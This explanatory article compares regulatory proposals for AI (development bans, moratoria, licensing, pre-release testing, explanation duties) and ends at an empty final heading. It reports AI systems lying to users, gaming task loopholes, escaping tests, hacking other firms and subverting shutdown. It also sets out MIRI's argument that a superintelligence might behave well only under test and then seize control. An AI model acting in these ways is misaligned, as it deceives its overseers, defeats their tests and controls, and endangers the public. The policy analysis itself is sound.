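# AI Development Bans, Mandatory Testing and Required Explanations: A Comparison of Regulatory Proposals

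## Banning, testing and explaining AI: what the three options mean

Governments face three proposals for controlling artificial intelligence. One would ban the development of the most powerful systems. Another would allow development but require tests, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before anyone uses a system. A third would require organisations that make decisions with AI to explain those decisions to the people they affect. People who want a ban mostly fear a system that humans cannot control, while those who want explanations worry about everyday decisions, such as parole or a loan, that nobody can account for. Some people in both groups also support testing. The proposals apply at different stages, so it helps to follow one model from the data centre to a decision about a single person.

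### The life of a model

A development ban is a legal prohibition on building a class of AI system, whether or not the developer intends to release it. It applies before training starts. During training, the developer runs a computation, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output.

The company's engineers then usually use the new model to write code and run experiments, and may use it to help build its successor. Using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Whether a law covers this stage depends on its wording. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before anyone uses it, and "use" can include the company's own. But Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in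 autumn 2025 that developers of the most powerful models submit them for government testing before offering them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Unless the text says otherwise, a rule like that doesn't cover the months of internal use before release.

A company can release a model through an app or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Post-deployment monitoring (continued testing, incident reporting and correction after a system is in use) works much better in the first case, because the company can change or withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department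 of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Other firms now build products on the model. Suppose a bank buys access and sets up a tool to screen loan applications, and the tool turns someone down. Under an explanation duty, which applies at this last stage, the applicant can demand to know why the system gave that output in their case. The bank must answer, although it may need information from the developer to do so.

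### Thresholds and licences

Bans and testing rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often fall back on a compute threshold: a number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which a rule applies. California's S.B. 53, a law of 2025, places its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for general-purpose models at 10²⁵, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules. The exact number matters a good deal. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the lower threshold caught roughly six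 times as many. (The three largest all dated from 2025, which suggests that the list trails the real frontier.)

A compute threshold is workable for a ban or a training licence because a developer knows before it starts roughly how much computation it plans to use. Capabilities have to be predicted, or measured once the model exists. But computation is only a proxy for danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The EU addresses this problem by letting its AI Office designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

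Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a US Senate committee in May 2023. He wanted an agency that would issue licences for work beyond some level of capability and could withdraw them, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Later that month, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman co-wrote for OpenAI, proposed adding an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It opposed licences or audits for models below the capability threshold. It also rejected a halt to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, arguing that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime.

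A duty to test is weaker than a licence. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework centred on compulsory evaluation of AI models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators had not finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace.

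Something close to a licence can also exist without a law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress described this as a practice of government approval for public release, although that June's federal testing framework was voluntary on paper.

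### Banning a system, banning a use, and pausing

A ban on a use forbids one application of a model but not the model itself. The EU AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, but a company may still build and sell a model that could do the scoring. Use bans and development bans need different inspectors, because enforcing the first means examining how firms and agencies treat people, while enforcing the second means finding a computation inside a data centre, possibly before it has affected anyone. The bans also protect against different harms. A list of forbidden uses offers little protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, and a ban on superintelligence does not help a person whom a crude scoring system has wrongly flagged to the police.

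A moratorium is a ban that ends at a set date or when a stated condition is met. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. They did not seek to halt all AI development. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, among others, as precedents for stopping a technology. The letter sets both a date and a condition but has no rule for what happens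 if the six months end before the protocols are ready.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no end date for the ban it proposes. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. It names no body to judge either condition, so in practice such a moratorium could last indefinitely. A moratorium can also cover infrastructure, as in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

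### Where "explicability" comes from

The case for explanations draws on medical ethics. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles, issued by bodies such as a House of Lords committee and the engineering association IEEE. Most fitted the four principles that doctors and bioethicists already use: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The four did not cover one recurring demand, which appeared under names such as transparency, accountability and intelligibility. All six groups wanted people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them. The paper called this explicability and defined it as answering both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

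Floridi and colleagues joined the questions for a practical reason. A small number of people design systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and often only experts understand how those systems work. Holding a company responsible for a bad outcome requires some understanding of why it happened. A technical description is also of limited use to a rejected borrower who cannot find out whom to complain to. They therefore recommended that individuals be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, and that courts be able to scrutinise them.

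The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI took up the idea the following year. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list explicability as one of four ethical principles. The guidelines tie explicability to a person's ability to contest a decision, and make accountability a separate requirement. Explicability is broader than the kind of explanation in the loan example. A bank could publish full documentation and name a responsible officer, and still be unable to say why its tool refused a particular applicant.

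### Who has to prove what

Under a permanent development ban, a developer can argue that a project falls outside the legal definition, but no evidence of safety makes a prohibited system lawful. A moratorium puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume development, and the standard can be very high. The signatories of the pause letter applied the standard a prosecutor must meet in a criminal trial, "beyond a reasonable doubt", to the safety of the product.

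Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the regulator can withhold approval if the evidence is inconclusive. If a law requires testing but gives the regulator no veto, the model can be released by default. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block deployment if a private verifier found a product too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The government would have to persuade a judge, so a model with unclear test results would be released.

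An explanation duty is less demanding in one respect, because the firm has to account for a decision it has already made rather than show that its system is safe or accurate in general. The person who receives the explanation usually then has to challenge the decision themselves.

| Option | What the law forbids | What the developer must show | What the regulator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
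| Development ban | Building the defined class of system | At most, that a project falls outside the definition | Find prohibited training and stop it |
| Moratorium | The same, until a date or condition | That the condition for ending the ban holds, if there is one | Find and stop training; judge the condition |
| Licensing | Training or use without approval | Enough evidence of safety to win approval | Assess evidence; refuse and withdraw licences |
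| Pre-deployment testing without a veto | Use before the tests or a deadline | That it ran the tests or submitted to them | Test in time; seek a court order if the results are alarming |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Concealing incidents or leaving known faults in place | Incident reports and corrections | Investigate; order changes or withdrawal |
| Ban on a use | One application of AI | That it does not sell or run the system for that purpose | Inspect how firms and agencies use AI |
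| Explanation duty | Deciding about a person without giving reasons | Why the system gave this output (often the deploying firm's job) | Check explanations against the system; handle complaints |

A legislature can adopt several of these rows at once, and proposals have combined them from early on. Floridi and colleagues wanted a right to an explanation, public debate about which tasks society should never delegate to AI, an EU agency comparable to the European Medicines Agency, and monitoring after release like that for drugs. Measures can also follow one another. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence but pause other advanced development only until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. If the regulator could reject models, that pause would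 end in a licensing system. Mixed schemes can give one office many duties. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the work that the July 2026 version of that House bill would involve: licensing independent verification organisations (private bodies authorised to audit or test AI developers against set standards), reviewing incident reports, and advising on emergency orders to suspend training or deployment.

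### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

The pause letter and Altman's call for licensing came within two months of each other in the spring of 2023. That autumn, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety whose compute threshold became the reference point for most later state bills. The more demanding proposals then stalled, as CSIS recounts. Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, and the frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices. President Donald Trump's administration opposed such state regulation, but it became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered a compulsory review before release but settled on a voluntary one in June.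 Meanwhile, Congress moved towards firmer rules. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July, as did the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill for federal oversight of both development and deployment. On 3 September Sanders announced his ban, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright prohibition of superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 19 November, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published a further bipartisan plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

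## The case for banning the development of superintelligent AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had already made the argument behind Sanders's bill to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would cause human extinction if someone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. They don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible, but they think that nobody knows how to make one, that the first serious failure would probably leave no chance to try again, and that governments should stop the attempt until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also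 from MIRI, briefly restates this reasoning and proposes a draft treaty based on it.

### The argument

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting up to trillions of weights until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they mostly cannot read how the resulting system works. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing a system rather than building it. A developer can reward the behaviour it wants, but it cannot write a chosen goal into the weights, and the rewarded behaviour may come from a goal that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human appetite. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but the resulting taste for sweetness also led their descendants to invent sweeteners with no calories.

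As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to faults in the models of 2025. Users could still coax forbidden answers out of them, and some models exploited loopholes in their tasks or lied to users, although developers had tried to train this out. These faults show that training is imprecise, but they are weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would pursue, since a model that cheats on a coding task need not have any aim beyond the task. The MIRI researchers conclude that because the field has not solved the easy versions of the problem, it is unlikely to solve the hard one before somebody builds a superintelligence.

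Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a different kind of disaster from the other AI risks they list, which include economic collapse, war, engineered viruses and police states. They expect that humanity would probably survive those, but a superintelligence could take control permanently. It might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. This argument depends heavily on whether superior intelligence would give a system power over the people who own the data centres and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, because a system with internet access could earn money, break into computers, and persuade or pay people to act for it. Someone who doubts this can accept that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) is unsolved and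 still oppose a ban, because engineers could learn from a failure they had contained.

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from failures, but supporters of a ban think this will not work for superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when a system is too weak or too confined to overpower its developers, and "after", when it is neither. Developers can run tests only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot retrieve for repairs after launch. Unlike a probe, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If so, good test results would be least reliable for the most dangerous systems, even if they are informative about weaker ones.

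That is also why supporters of a ban reject licensing. A licence is useful if the regulator can tell a safe application from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues think that no regulator or standards body could do this for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how. They concede that a ban is usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology, but defend this one as an exception.

Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, far short of the near-certainty in the book's title. They call this risk unacceptable, and note that governments demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They base the figure on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such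 as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These are personal judgements about an event with no precedent, and most of the survey's respondents gave less than 10%. Even a high figure would not be enough to justify a ban, which would also have to reduce the risk by more than the alternatives would. Amodei, for example, gives one of the higher estimates but runs a company that builds frontier models.

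Supporters want to stop well short of superintelligence because the final advances could come quickly. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think a substantially superhuman system could follow within months or a few years. In late 2025, they cited forecasts that AI research would be automated sometime between 2028 and 2033. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, wrote in December 2026 that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The MIRI treaty would therefore halt progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, even if that system is no smarter than its makers.

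### Milder premises, and support inside the companies

People can also support a ban on weaker assumptions. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble lists concerns from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, so a signatory may worry far more about unemployment than about hostile AI. Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models.

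Scientific consensus would answer the MIRI argument, because it would mean that somebody had learned how to make a superintelligence safe. Public buy-in is a separate demand, so the prohibition would continue if scientists agreed on a safe design but the public did not want it. The signatories are therefore claiming a democratic right to refuse the technology as well as a right to protection from it.

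Some of the support for Sanders's bill came from current employees of AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take such a gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their statements show that some people close to the work support the bill, but not how many.

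The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta and OpenAI each promised in 2025 to stop development if a system exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, accused all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep these promises, and pointed to the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers.

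According to the findings in Sanders's U.S. Senate data centre bill, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing or pausing AI development if others did the same. Hassabis's condition covered other companies as well as other countries. Executives with this view could support a treaty like MIRI's and still oppose a law that binds only American companies.

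### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text. They introduced it on 23 September, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and later became S. 5493.

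The wording of the central definition seems to have changed between the two dates. The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued with the announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. As Stan describes the text of 23 September, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or if, whatever its general abilities, it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Dropping "match" matters because a ban on matching human performance could have covered a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually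 means AI at about the human level.

The bill may cover such products anyway, because it separately prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds deceiving humans, modifying one's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, and the ban includes internal deployment.

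Reason objects that the sponsors have already said today's models have these traits. When they introduced the bill, they stated that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Read literally, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems as soon as it became law. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, which is compatible with Reason's reading, since most AI software is far from the frontier. On this reading, the ban on precursors would bind developers immediately, unlike the ban on superintelligence, which concerns a machine that no company has announced.

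Alongside the permanent bans, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the government would control both conditions, an administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing minimal rules.

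Under the licensing system that would follow, developers and sellers of advanced AI could operate only with a charter from the department. They would have to submit a plan before starting development and win final approval before public deployment. The department, a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and, in other systems, the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

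The argument for a ban raises doubts about whether developers could comply with the removal duty. If engineers cannot set a model's goals by editing its weights, they may also be unable to remove one ability without affecting the others. The sponsors' summary does not include a method for doing so. A developer that could not satisfy the department might have to withdraw the model.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce, so a team that started a run knowing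 that a precursor trait might well appear could be liable even if it had hoped to avoid one.

The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, and to use export controls and coordination with allies for the same purpose. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The domestic pause would not depend on these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The MIRI researchers' own work lends this objection some support. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That might be enough time to set up a regulator, but the MIRI researchers think solving alignment could take decades.

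The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Fortune noted. The day before its introduction, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he had repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" to ban only recursive self-improvement, thinking it might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the full bill, but Reason observes that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

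### MIRI's draft treaty

A national ban would not stop development in other countries, and Scher and colleagues start from this problem. They estimate that even if the United States and China both halted development, the next-closest country would take the lead within a couple of years without global enforcement. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the two powers through an Executive Council, that would aim to include every country. It would limit both the computation used in training and the research that makes training more efficient, because both make AI more capable.

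The draft treaty prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for Sanders's pause. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need the coalition's approval and must be monitored, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Two freely downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model like them, but Sanders's pause would not. The MIRI researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year. The parties could change the limits later.

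Enforcement depends on tracking AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors that few companies can make. The coalition would find existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence services, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

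The chip limit supports the outright prohibition well, but it does much less to enforce the approval rule. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibition's threshold of 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach the approval rule's threshold of 10²². Someone with a small, legal cluster could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed.

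Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. These mechanisms would let owners use the chips more freely, with fewer visits.

The draft treaty's most unusual provisions are its limits on research. They would outlaw work that advances AI towards superintelligence, including certain kinds of machine-learning research, and work that could defeat the treaty's monitoring. Without these limits, a laboratory could stay under the computing limit and still make steady progress through better software. Research is harder for inspectors to detect than chips, because it can involve only a few people with an idea, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. The draft also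 provides for export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that cheat or don't join, and for disrupting a superintelligence project if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo benefits from better AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing ahead would carry a greater risk of such abuse. They also accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and offer a version that governments could introduce in stages. The treaty would last until superintelligence could be developed safely. In that respect it is closer to the *Statement on Superintelligence* than to the Sanders bill, which sets no condition for ending its ban on superintelligence.

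### Stopping data centres, or self-improvement

Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented the plan with him, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

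The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts whose equipment suits AI work, meaning it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. A person could support all of these conditions without believing that superintelligence is possible. One is federal approval of AI products before release, and others concern job losses, sharing the wealth from AI, electricity bills, the climate, union labour, and a local right to refuse a data centre.

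The bill is an indirect way to prevent superintelligence. It would cap the growth of American computing rather than stop any particular system, since developers could keep training in their existing data centres and improving their algorithms. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or use of models, to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean nearly every country.

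California's legislators have targeted recursive self-improvement instead. On 7 December 2026 they introduced a package that they described as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The powers Newsweek describes in the two main bills are more flexible than a moratorium and closer to "speed limits", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power a company devotes to frontier research, and delay or restrict the internal deployment of models that automate AI research. Companies would also have to use a minimum share of their computing to reduce risks.

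The other bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally or release it. The same office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. Unlike Sanders's pause, which would stop work until officials were ready, both bills would let it continue until an official intervened. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar states from regulating model development for three years, which could override some of these requirements.

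The proposals would send inspectors to look for very different things:

| Proposal | What a developer would have to stop | What a regulator would have to detect | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent bans | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait | What models can do, including models that never leave the company | Nothing |
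| The same Act: pause | Developing systems at or above 10²⁵ training operations | Large training runs in the United States | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unapproved training above 10²², and some research | Hidden chips, the use of known chips, and secret research, in every country | The ability to develop superintelligence safely |
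| Data centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Construction, power capacity and cooling equipment | New laws that meet the bill's conditions and end it |
| California's SB 27 | Research computing above a limit, and internal uses that the state delays | How a company divides its computing and uses its models internally | The state's decision |

Data centre construction is the easiest of these to detect, but stopping it does the least to stop a specific model. The ban on precursor traits targets the danger most directly, but inspectors would have to recognise abilities in a company's unreleased systems. To make enforcement easier, SB 27 requires monthly reports, with independent verification, on how each company divides its computing between research, reducing risks and serving customers. The data centre bill would let the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas and conduct inspections.

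### What the public wants

A survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, was one of the few to ask the same people about a ban, regulation and the status quo. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute characterised as fast, unregulated development. For advanced AI more broadly, 73% wanted robust regulation.

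The survey's sponsor campaigns for a prohibition, and the wording helps its case, since few people will defend "unregulated" development or oppose proof of safety. The 64% also combines two positions that lead to different laws. People who want proof first could be content with the Statement's conditional prohibition, or even with strict licensing, while people who answered "never" want the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. Still, the survey suggests that in 2025 the public was far from giving the buy-in that the Statement requires before anyone builds a superintelligence.

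## The case for government approval before release

People who want superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe could also accept a law that allows development but requires each company to prove its model safe before releasing it. Governments already require this kind of proof for new drugs and aircraft. Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the strictest of the current approval bills, says AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems are widely used, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

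Supporters of approval distrust the companies' assurances about as much as supporters of a ban do, but they have more faith that outside examiners can tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one, at least among the models companies are building now. Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that AI companies "write their own rules" even as their models escape from tests and hack other firms. Sen. Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress made the same mistake when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. Even before this year's incidents, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing.

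### How drug approval works

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The company first gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it works. It then compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. More people take the drug only as the evidence improves. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. To sell a drug that succeeds, the company must submit its results for a named use and dose and wait for FDA approval.

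Congress needed two laws to establish that last requirement. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and a 1938 law required makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But applications took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

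The AI proposals divide in the same way. Under the framework for compulsory CAISI evaluations described earlier, a developer could release its model once a deadline passed, as in 1938. A licensing requirement follows the 1962 model, so a slow or undecided regulator delays the product.

The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the side effect occurs in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Among ten million users, that could still mean almost 10,000 injuries. Manufacturers must therefore keep reporting harms, and a drug can be withdrawn years after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after selling it for five years, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

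### Where the comparison fails

A drug application specifies a disease, a dose and a group of patients, so it is clear what the trial has to measure. A general-purpose model has no such defined set of uses. The same model may help a pupil with an essay and a stranger look for flaws in a bank's software. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but customers find new uses for a model far more quickly, by writing a different prompt or connecting it to a new tool.

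The statistics of drug trials don't carry over well either. A trial can estimate how often a drug causes side effects because patients aren't trying to cause them. People who misuse a model search for a request that gets past its safeguards, and can share it once they find it, so 10,000 harmless answers in a test are weak evidence about the worst answer a determined user can obtain. The bills also mainly address very rare, very large events, and nobody can run enough trials to estimate how often a model would cause one.

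Developers update AI models all the time, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The Great American AI Act, a House proposal of June 2026, addresses this problem with a definition of "material modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A strict definition would make minor updates wait for review, while a loose one could let the model in use gradually become different from the one that was approved.

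Early drug trials also mostly endanger volunteers who have agreed to the risk, but an AI model that breaks out of a test can harm people who have not. The FDA's power to object before the first human dose is therefore an important part of the comparison, and a rule that applies only at public release has no equivalent. The risk to outsiders also makes the final decision harder. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks largely for the same patients, whereas an AI regulator would have to weigh the convenience of millions of users against a small chance of disaster for everyone else.

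Aircraft are a better comparison for large, sudden failures, but aviation regulators certify designs against detailed engineering requirements, many of which they wrote after investigating crashes. AI has no such body of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation rely on methods that do not yet exist. A new AI regulator could copy the FDA's procedures within a year or two, but developing tests as informative as a drug trial would take much longer.

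### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

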